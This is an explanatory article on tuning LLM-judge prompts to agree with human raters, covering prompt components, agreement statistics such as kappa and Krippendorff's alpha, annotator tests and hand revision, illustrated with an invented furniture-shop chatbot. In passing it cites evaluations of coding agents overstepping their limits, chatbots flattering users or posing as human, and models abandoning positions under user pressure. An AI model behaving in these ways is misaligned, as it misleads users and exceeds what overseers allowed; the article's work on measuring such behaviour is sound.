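# Tuning Judge Prompts to Match Human Labels

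## What is an LLM judge, and why is its prompt tuned to human labels?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, the prompt, with text of its own. An LLM judge, or simply a judge, is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other AI systems. A company might use one to check its chatbot's replies, and a researcher might use one to decide which of two summaries is better. The judge works from a judge prompt: written instructions, criteria and sometimes examples, which a developer joins to the output under evaluation. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as a formula:

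$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the output under evaluation, $C$ is the text around it (mostly the judge prompt), $\oplus$ joins the two, $P_{LLM}$ is the model, and $E$ is the resulting grade. Tuning a judge prompt means rewriting $C$, by hand or by program, until $E$ matches human raters' labels more often, without changing the model.

LLM judges spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics are a weak guide to the quality of a story or a piece of advice. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words that an output shares with a reference text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used a judge and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers reported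 checking the judge against people.

### Origin

The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of an idea others had already tried. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the same pairs. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a rater in 85% of cases on the first part of the questions, and two raters agreed with each other in 81%.

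That comparison led people to take LLM judges seriously, but it somewhat favors GPT-4 because it leaves out ties. Excluding them removed more than a third of the votes, presumably including many of the close calls. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, and on the second part of the questions two raters agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a rater did (66%). Agreement also depended on the models being compared, from about 70% when they were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

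*JudgeBench* (2024) was a later, harder test, on which GPT-4o scored about 57% overall when prompted to write its own answer first. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct solutions provided. On average, the models judged 96.5% of the answers correctly, but this figure is inflated because the reference verdicts came partly from a vote among the same models.

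### What a judge returns

Most judges answer in one of three forms: pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a preference between two outputs. Pass or fail suits a criterion that an output either meets or does not. A score allows for degrees, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Preferences are more stable, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. A developer can also combine forms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models' answers respect human rights, judges return both a two-way label (aligned or misaligned) and a rating from 1 to 9.

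An invented example will help from here on. An online furniture shop runs a support chatbot, and the shop wants a judge to grade each of the chatbot's answers pass or fail on whether it answers the customer without inventing a policy. The shop, its chatbot and all the numbers attached to them are made up. A first judge prompt might read:

> You are checking a support chatbot's answers to customers of a furniture shop. You will see the customer's question, the shop's policy pages and the chatbot's answer.
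>
> Pass the answer only if it (1) answers the customer's question and (2) does not invent a policy.
>
> Example: a customer asks about a late sofa, and the chatbot promises a refund that the policy pages do not mention. Grade: FAIL.
>
> Explain your reasoning in two or three sentences. Then write PASS or FAIL alone on the last line.

### The parts of a judge prompt

The furniture prompt contains the usual parts: the task, the criteria, the scale (here only two grades), an example, an instruction to reason before grading, and an output format. It also includes the policy pages as reference material. Researchers have tested what most of these parts contribute.

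In the evidence so far, criteria are the most important part of a judge prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a prompt that only asks which response is better with one that asks for separate marks on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured the effect of removing parts of a prompt. With a full prompt containing criteria, a description of every score from 1 to 5, and a model answer, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell to 0.591 without the criteria and score descriptions, to 0.638 without the model answer, and to 0.487 with all of these removed. Removing them all lowered the correlation more for a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.641 to 0.346.

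The rating scale in a judge's prompt can change the grades. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges to rate how toxic sentences were on several scales and converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points. The problem came mainly from a scale of −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity too high, probably because they read zero more as "neutral" than as a midpoint. Longer prompts that described the scores reduced the problem. But in tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five.

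Worked examples can make a judge more consistent, but they can also bias its verdicts. With three of them in the prompt, GPT-4 in the 2023 study gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places in 77.5% of cases, up from 65%. Zheng and colleagues still left examples out of their default prompt because they quadrupled the cost and might introduce new biases. When *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the graded answers byte-for-byte identical and varied only the examples in the judge prompt, the verdicts changed, which supports the concern about bias.

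When the prompt included criteria and a model answer, telling GPT-4o to reason before grading barely changed its correlation with human scores (0.666 with written reasoning, 0.664 without). Reasoning helped more when both were removed (0.487 with it, 0.422 without). Current models usually reason before they answer without being told to, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering their judges' reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither the judges' accuracy nor the kind of mistakes they made. A written rationale also gives the developer something to read when a grade looks wrong.

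The output format lets a program collect the grades. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, but a simple text search may catch only one of them. Somebody also has to decide how to count any of the judge's answers that the program cannot read. Counting them as rejections can make a judge that breaks the format look strict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* counted them this way, but checked that leaving them out did not change its rankings.

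### Where people use judges

MT-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the judge's verdicts determine how the models rank. LLM judges are also used to check live products, as in the furniture shop. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies this second use with 600 German–English shopping conversations that raters had scored for bias, toxicity and personalization. It treats tuning as recurring maintenance because the conversations that reach a deployed judge change over time.

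The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with the known solution. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to tasks without a single checkable answer by combining several weighted criteria, written for the particular task, into the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example with 402 instructions and about seven pass-or-fail criteria for each. Its judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps. The trained model's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. A judge's mistakes can carry over into the model being trained. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges as sources of reward and found that the choice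 of judge alone substantially changed the trained model's quality.

### Why a plausible first prompt departs from the raters

Some judges match human labels closely with their first prompt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a plain prompt to grade short factual answers, and the judge agreed with a human rater on 98% to 100% of a sample. When the correct answer is known and the criterion is clear, tuning can improve agreement very little.

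Most criteria are less clear. Suppose the judge must decide whether the furniture shop's chatbot has invented a policy. A customer asks to return a mattress after 40 days, but the policy allows only 30. The chatbot states the limit correctly and adds that the shop "may be able to make an exception". The raters, who work in customer support, fail the answer because customers will treat the remark as a promise. The judge passes it, and nothing in the prompt rules that out. Raters learn this kind of thing from their work or from a guideline, the instructions written for them. One obvious remedy is to paste the guideline into the judge prompt.

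Often, though, the prompt's author has not yet fully worked out the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers building automatic checks for model outputs and found that they kept revising their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it". So people will discover some of what a judge prompt needs only after they start labeling.

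The prompt's wording also affects how strict the judge is, usually without anyone having chosen the level. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that with a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their judges' errors on the exam answers were wrong answers marked as correct. With a long, detailed prompt, the share was 52.4%, though overall accuracy barely changed. The model matters just as much. On the items where judges almost all agreed, some models erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. A developer who writes one sensible prompt and picks one good model therefore also sets a level of strictness, which would match the human raters' only by luck.

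Human raters also disagree with each other, so a mismatch between the judge and a human label isn't always the judge's error. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, two raters each accepted or rejected the same answers, and they agreed on 85% of them in one dataset and 86% in the other.

### The tuning loop

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, describe the usual practice: choose the criteria, set up the judge, adjust its model and prompt, grade everything, and report how well the grades track some reference. Tuning to human labels makes the middle of that sequence more disciplined. In the furniture shop it goes like this:

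1. Label a sample. Two support agents grade 400 chatbot answers without seeing the judge's grades, and settle their differences by discussion.
2. Split the labels into three sets. The shop takes 120 training labels to find faults and propose changes, 120 validation labels to choose among prompts, and 160 test labels, which nobody looks at until the end.
3. Run the judge on the training items.
4. Read the mismatches. The judge and the agents differ on 27 of the 120. In 19 of these the judge passed an answer that the agents failed, mostly for hinting at exceptions. In the other 8 it failed an answer that admitted the policy pages were silent and referred the customer to a person, which the agents consider correct.
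5. Revise the prompt. One new sentence states that any exception missing from the policy pages counts as an invented policy, even if the chatbot offers it only as a possibility. Another covers referrals.
6. Choose. The shop runs several revised prompts on the validation items and keeps the best, which matches 106 of 120 labels (88%). If there is still progress to make, it goes back to step 3.
7. Test once. The chosen prompt matches 136 of the 160 test labels (85%).

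The shop should report the last figure. The validation figure will tend to be too high because the shop chose this prompt for doing well on those items. The test figure would also tend to be too high if the shop revised the prompt after seeing the result and then tested again on the same 160 labels. A person or an optimizer (a program that proposes and selects new versions of the prompt) can carry out steps 4 to 6.

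Published work is often less strict than this. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to rate whether generated sentences were faithful to the facts supplied. They labelled 540 items for tuning and held out another 108, with the judge's scores and the models' names hidden during labelling. They then revised the prompt repeatedly using one judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.555 on the tuning items and 0.350 on the held-out ones. With the same prompt, a different model, Kimi K3, scored 0.712 and 0.711. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's result reflects overfitting, meaning a gain that does not carry over to new items. This is plausible, though 108 items is a small sample. They also used the held-out results when they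 chose Kimi, so those items served partly as a validation set and no untouched test set remained.

Outsiders can spot such things only if developers disclose how they tuned the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues ask developers to report which prompts and models they tried, when they decided to stop, and whether they changed the criteria during tuning.

### How this differs from retraining the judge

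A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training, and fine-tuning adjusts them further. To fine-tune a judge, a developer collects instructions, outputs and grades, often many thousands, and trains the model to reproduce the grades. Gu and colleagues list several such judges and note that they tend to do well on their own developers' tests but generalize poorly beyond them.

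Tuning the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it works even on a model that the developer can reach only through a paid service. A person can also read exactly what changed and undo a change by deleting a sentence. Leaving the weights unchanged also means the prompt can only use abilities the model already has, but better use of those abilities can still improve its judging considerably. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including questions it could solve when asked separately. A prompt that had it solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and one that included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand cut them to 3.

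How well a tuned prompt matches human labels also depends on the model that runs it. On Kochelka and colleagues' 108 held-out items, the same final prompt gave a kappa of 0.755 with Claude Opus 5 and 0.350 with DeepSeek, the model they had tuned it on.

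## How is agreement between a judge and human raters measured?

One judge can match the human labels more often than another and still be worse at finding bad answers. The measure determines which judge looks better, so a developer has to choose the measure before tuning starts.

### Pass-or-fail labels

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the rater give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it counts all matches equally, including those that take no skill. Suppose that raters label 100 of the furniture chatbot's answers, passing 90 and failing 10. A judge that passes everything has 90% raw agreement without having found a single bad answer. Now take a judge that catches 8 of the 10 failures but wrongly fails 9 good answers:

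| | Raters pass | Raters fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This judge matches the raters on 81 + 8 = 89 answers, so its raw agreement is slightly lower than that of the judge that passes everything.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

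$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement, $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the judge and the rater give label $k$, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. For the judge that passes everything:

$$P_e = 1.00 \times 0.90 + 0.00 \times 0.10 = 0.90, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0$$

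For the judge that catches 8 failures:

$$P_e = 0.83 \times 0.90 + 0.17 \times 0.10 = 0.764, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.764}{1 - 0.764} \approx 0.53$$

The choice of measure determines which judge tuning produces. An optimizer that maximizes raw agreement would keep the judge that passes everything, while one that maximizes kappa would keep the judge that finds failures. Raw agreement can mislead people too. The shop's final prompt matched 136 of 160 test labels, or 85%. If the agents had failed 24 of those 160 answers, a judge that passed everything would also have scored 85%.

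Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake that may matter very differently to the shop. The miss rate is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it fails. The judge in the table misses 2 of 10 failures (20%) and raises false alarms on 9 of 90 good answers (10%). The judge that passes everything has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. If a missed promise costs the shop a refund and a false alarm takes an agent a minute to read, the shop needs both rates.

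When a developer needs a single number, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good answers passed. It is 0.85 for the judge in the table and 0.50 for the one that passes everything. Youden's $J$, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, puts the same information on a different scale, with values of 0.70 and 0 for these judges. The paper's argument concerns judges used to compare models' failure rates. If a model's true failure rate is $\pi$ and the judge's false-alarm rate is $f$, the judge will report a failure rate of $f + J\pi$. With a $J$ of 0.70, a true difference of 10 points between two models shows up as 7 points, provided the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate are each the same for both models.

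### When failures are rare

Kappa depends on the share of failures as well as on the judge. Here is the same judge, with its miss rate of 20% and false-alarm rate of 10%, on three sets of answers:

| Share of answers that raters fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Kappa falls by more than two thirds while raw agreement rises. So a developer can't fairly compare kappas from two datasets if failures are more common in one than in the other. If the shop improves its chatbot, the judge's kappa may drop even though the judge is as good as before.

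The low kappa in the last row is still somewhat useful. With 2% failures, the judge would flag 114 of every 1,000 answers, and only 16 of those would be bad. An agent who had to read all the flagged answers would probably find the kappa of 0.21 a better description of the judge than the $J$ of 0.70.

Kappa can fall to zero or below when failures are very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether AI coding agents overstep their limits. Kappa between its Gemini 3 Flash judge and human raters was 0.85 for file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper explains that when nearly every label is "no violation", chance agreement is close to 1, so a few mismatches can make kappa negative. That is correct, but a handful of violations is also too few to show that the judge can detect them. The average kappa over all four measures, 0.30, describes none of them well.

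*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which imply a chance agreement of about 0.69. If the raters had used two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50 whatever the judge did. The figures therefore point to unbalanced labels, although the paper attributes the gap to balanced ones.

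Some researchers drop kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two labels, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, so it ranks judges exactly as raw agreement does. On the shop's 100 answers, it gives 0.80 to the judge that passes everything and 0.78 to the one that catches failures. AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates, gives them 0.89 and 0.86. All three measures score the judge that passes everything higher, so they are poor targets for tuning, though they may be reasonable for describing how consistently people label a skewed dataset.

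Reporting several measures together is safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this because a low kappa can result from either inconsistent judging or a shortage of one label. A developer can also find and label more failures to estimate the miss rate more precisely.

### Scores and larger groups of raters

When the labels are scores, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as harshly as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

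$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the judge gives score $i$ and the rater gives score $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With linear weights, $|i-j|$, the penalty for a 1 against a 5 is four times the penalty for a 4 against a 5. With quadratic weights, $(i-j)^2$, it is sixteen times as large. Weighted kappa penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, but like plain kappa, it can be low despite high agreement when most labels are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in court decisions, reports scores for the form of summaries that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. The weighted kappa was still −0.11, because most scores were the same. For a count whose values were more spread out,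 kappa with linear weights was 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, even if some labels are missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. For scores, larger differences can count for more. Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled, whereas kappa uses each grader's own label frequencies. In practice this often makes little difference. On the shop's 100 answers, for example, alpha is 0.53 for the judge that catches failures and −0.05 for the one that passes everything. A single alpha for a group doesn't show which member disagrees with the others.

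Rank correlation compares the order in which the judge and the raters place the items. Spearman's version correlates the ranks, while Kendall's compares the number of pairs that both put in the same order with the number they order differently. Both measure how well the judge tells better items from worse, regardless of how strict it is. A judge that always scores exactly one point below the raters has perfect rank correlation with them but zero raw agreement. It could choose the best of five answers, but it would be unreliable for deciding which answers clear a pass mark. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, also ignores strictness.

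Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the rater's. It detects a judge that always scores one point too low, but it can also be low for a judge that gives every item the most common score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports the ratings in SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5. The experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would therefore be off by only 0.33 points on average, but it would never identify an inconsistent summary.

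### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

None of these measures has an obvious pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale from 1977 on which a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". With nothing else changed, the shop's judge would be rated "substantial" if 50% of the answers were bad, "moderate" if 10% were and "fair" if 2% were. Errors in the labels also limit how high measured agreement can go, even for a perfect judge.

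Researchers usually compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same task. If a second person would match the labels no better than the judge does, a low kappa may reflect a hard or vague task more than a bad judge. A judge can also agree with each rater more often than the raters agree with each other, if it makes fewer careless mistakes than they do.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether models abandoned a position when a user challenged it with philosophical arguments. The kappa between the judge and human labels was 0.514 on all 152 responses. Two people who labelled 30 of those responses had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the judge's kappa with the human labels on the same 30 was between 0.405 and 0.469. Much of the gap between 0.514 and 0.395 therefore comes from comparing different items. With only 30 items, a rough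 95% interval around the human–human kappa runs from below 0.1 to above 0.7, so the sample can't show that the judge is as good as a person. The paper's conclusion that borderline cases cause most of the disagreement is plausible.

Nearly equal kappas can also result from different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model kept, modified, abandoned or replaced a claim after a user disagreed. The kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert on 320 responses, and 0.54 between two experts on 100 of them. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100, but the judge gave their shared label in only 44.9% of those cases, so it can't have matched either expert on more than about 62 of the 100. With the four labels merged into two, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. It seems to have recognized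 whether a model kept its claim, but not to have separated the finer categories as the experts did.

Averages over several criteria can hide a problem too. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked chatbots' replies for behaviour such as flattery and pretending to be human. Their main judge had a kappa of 0.71 with human raters, and the raters had 0.76 with each other. A second study looked at each criterion separately. On flattery, the raters' kappa with each other was 0.76, while three different judges reached only 0.33 to 0.44 with the raters. On invented personal details, the main judge agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.95 against 0.90). These figures are rough because each criterion had only 20 replies, but all three judges fell short on flattery, so a developer should look there first.

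### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas by eye leaves open how close is close enough, and whether the difference is just luck. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. They recommend using at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Suppose the shop adds a third support agent, and all three agents label the same 100 answers. The test then works as follows:

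1. **Leave one rater out.** Set aside the first agent's labels. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining agents who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the first agent. (For scores, the test uses the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.)
2. **Compare the judge with that rater.** Count how often the judge is at least as close to the others as the first agent is, and how often the reverse holds. Ties count for both. Say that the judge is closer on 8 answers, the agent is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. The judge's advantage probability is then 88%, and the agent's is 92%.
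3. **Allow for the cost of labour.** Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the human figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.15, the judge's 88% has to beat 77%.
4. **Test for significance.** A *t*-test checks whether the judge's lead over the reduced figure could easily be chance:

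$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 when only the agent wins, −1 when only the judge wins and 0 for a tie; $\bar{d}$ is its average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers. In the example, $\bar{d} = 0.04$ and $s \approx 0.45$, so $t \approx -2.5$ and the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.008, which means the judge beats this agent.
5. **Repeat for every rater.** The test leaves out each agent in turn and corrects the *p*-values for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, here two of the three agents.

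The result depends heavily on the allowance $\varepsilon$. If the shop classed its agents as crowd workers and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, the same labels would give a *p*-value of about 0.09, and the judge would not beat the first agent. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every judge passed when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing the results.

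The study covered six models and ten datasets. With a basic prompt, none of the models passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with raters about as often as raters agreed with each other. Failing doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person, because a judge can also fail when the sample is too small, and the MT-Bench part of the study had only 120 items with about two raters each. In tests on samples of 100 SummEval items, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average share of raters beaten from 0 to 0.77, partly because the examples brought the spread of its scores closer to the experts'.

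Calderon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test that is relevant to the shop. When one label dominates, a judge that always gives it will tie with the left-out rater on most items, and ties count in the judge's favour. For example, a judge that always answered 5 would pass on SummEval's consistency scores. They propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that each label counts equally.

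The original test also works best when the same people label every item, which wasn't the case in 11 of the 20 datasets in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). *AltRA-Test* instead repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, measured as $1 - \alpha$, by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the test must show with statistical confidence that the alpha of the mixed labels stays above 0.56.

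Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when the prompt asked for reasoning, and in 95 when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods. Choosing the best result after the fact somewhat inflates the second figure. One dataset had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the task was labelling simple photographs, where a correct answer exists. Because the allowance grows as people disagree more, even a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

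### The *Judge's Verdict* rule

Han and colleagues use a different rule. They compared 54 judges with three expert raters on 1,994 answers to factual questions, which everyone scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges reached it. Since correlation ignores strictness, the rule then compares the judge's average kappa with the raters' kappas with each other:

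$$z = \frac{\kappa_{LLM} - \mu_{human}}{\sigma_{human}}$$

$\mu_{human}$ and $\sigma_{human}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of raters. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its $z$ is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its $z$ is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones. They leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. In the alternative annotator test, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score, although several labels may be reasonable on some tasks.

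The published $z$-scores don't quite follow the simple version of the rule. The raters' average kappa was 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 received a $z$ of −0.04, which is almost average. Han and colleagues explain that the human average they used changes depending on which judge joins the group.

A more serious problem is that the rule measures the judge against the spread among three kappas. Suppose the three pairs of raters have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. A judge with 0.75 gets a $z$ of about −6 and fails. If the pairs instead have 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is unchanged, but the same judge gets about −0.6 and counts as human-like. Uneven raters make the rule easier to pass, and labelling more items doesn't remove the effect if the raters really differ. The alternative annotator test is better for deciding whether to replace a rater, because the developer has to state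 how much worse the judge may be and the test accounts for sample size.

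## How do people revise a judge prompt by hand?

### Starting from the raters' guideline

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge prompt copied from the raters' guideline with a short rubric that only defines the quality being rated and the five possible scores. Four open models used each prompt to rate 1,941 replies from a shopping chatbot for toxicity, bias and personalization. The researchers compared the models' scores with the rounded average of three raters' scores.

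The guideline raised Krippendorff's alpha on toxicity for all four models. Alpha rose from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. The results on bias and personalization were mixed.

The large gains on toxicity probably came more from one line about the scale than from extra detail. In both texts 5 is the best score, so a perfectly polite reply gets a 5 for "toxicity", which is easy to misread. The guideline states near the top that 1 is worst and 5 is best, but readers of the short rubric have to infer this from the score descriptions. Llama seems to have read the short rubric's scale partly backwards, because reversing its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. The Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s, while raters gave most replies a 4 or 5. Janusko and colleagues treat the Qwen models' low scores as a separate fault, but the same misreading may have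 contributed. If a judge's agreement is below zero, the direction of the scale is the first thing to check.

Some parts of a guideline make sense only for human raters. Under this one, raters should read the customer's profile, go through the conversation turn by turn, and consult the examples when in doubt. The toxicity judges received a single exchange and no profile, and the published guideline contains no examples. A developer who reuses a guideline should give the judge whatever material the guideline mentions, or remove the mention.

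Guidelines also leave out what raters learn in training. New raters usually label a few items, compare their labels with agreed ones and discuss the differences. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that people remember this feedback, but a model needs it in writing. Even an incomplete guideline can help a lot. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested models on a labelling task rather than a judging one, marking the names of diseases in medical abstracts. On one dataset, the guideline raised GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of marks that are correct, from 0.46 to 0.73. On another, which also covered chemicals, the score rose only from 0.80 to 0.85. Kim and colleagues think the models mostly lacked the datasets' conventions, not medical knowledge.

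### Three kinds of mismatch

The rest of the work consists of reading the cases where the judge and the human label differ. Each mismatch has one of three causes:

- **Judge error.** The raters share a rule and applied it correctly, but the judge didn't follow it, perhaps because the prompt leaves it out.
- **Label error.** The label is wrong by the raters' own rule.
- **Unclear rule.** The guideline allows either grade, so careful raters could differ.

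Only judge errors call for changing the prompt alone. Of the furniture shop's 27 mismatches on its training labels, 22 are judge errors. They involve 14 answers that hint at exceptions and 8 that correctly refer the customer to a person. Two more are label errors. The agents remembered the old delivery fee of €39, so they failed answers that gave the €49 fee listed on the policy pages. The last three come from an unclear rule. The policy pages list a delivery time of 10 to 20 working days, and the chatbot said "about three weeks". The agents had argued over whether rounding counts as inventing a policy, and the support manager now has to decide.

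| Cause | Prompt before | Prompt after | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | (2) does not invent a policy. | (2) does not invent a policy. An exception that the policy pages do not mention counts as invented, even if the chatbot offers it only as a possibility. | Nothing |
| Label error | (2) does not invent a policy. | No change | The two labels, from FAIL to PASS |
| Unclear rule | (2) does not invent a policy. | (2) does not invent a policy. A rounded time or price counts as invented if it is better for the customer than the policy pages guarantee. | The guideline, and every label that the new rule affects |

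The shop could also add a sentence to the prompt that fails any delivery fee other than €39. This would raise agreement on the training labels, but it would make the judge worse by fitting the prompt to label errors. The agents have to recheck all 400 answers against the new rounding rule, including the test items, but whoever writes the prompt should still not look at the test items.

Judge errors often cluster around a few rules, which makes them easier to fix. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human annotator checked 521 fields in bibliography entries and disagreed on 102. In 44 of those, the judge gave its harshest label to a field that the annotator counted as a partial match. The paper points to two rules that the judge applied more strictly than the annotator did: how to treat related types of publication, and how to treat the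 preprint and published version of the same work. A natural first revision would be to add a sentence on each to the prompt. It helps to check first that the judge was given the same material as the raters, because *RubricCraft* (2026) treats what the judge is shown as a separate source of grading errors.

Label errors are common enough that a developer shouldn't assume the label is right. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on whether a cited passage supports a sentence. When another person regraded a sample of the disagreements from scratch, that person matched the first human in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 51%. One more opinion doesn't settle which grade is correct, but the original labels were a poor target on these items. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had adjudicators review sections of medical text that showed some sign of a factual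 error. Nearly half of the sections were included because the judge and at least one annotator disagreed, and most of all the sections reviewed contained an error.

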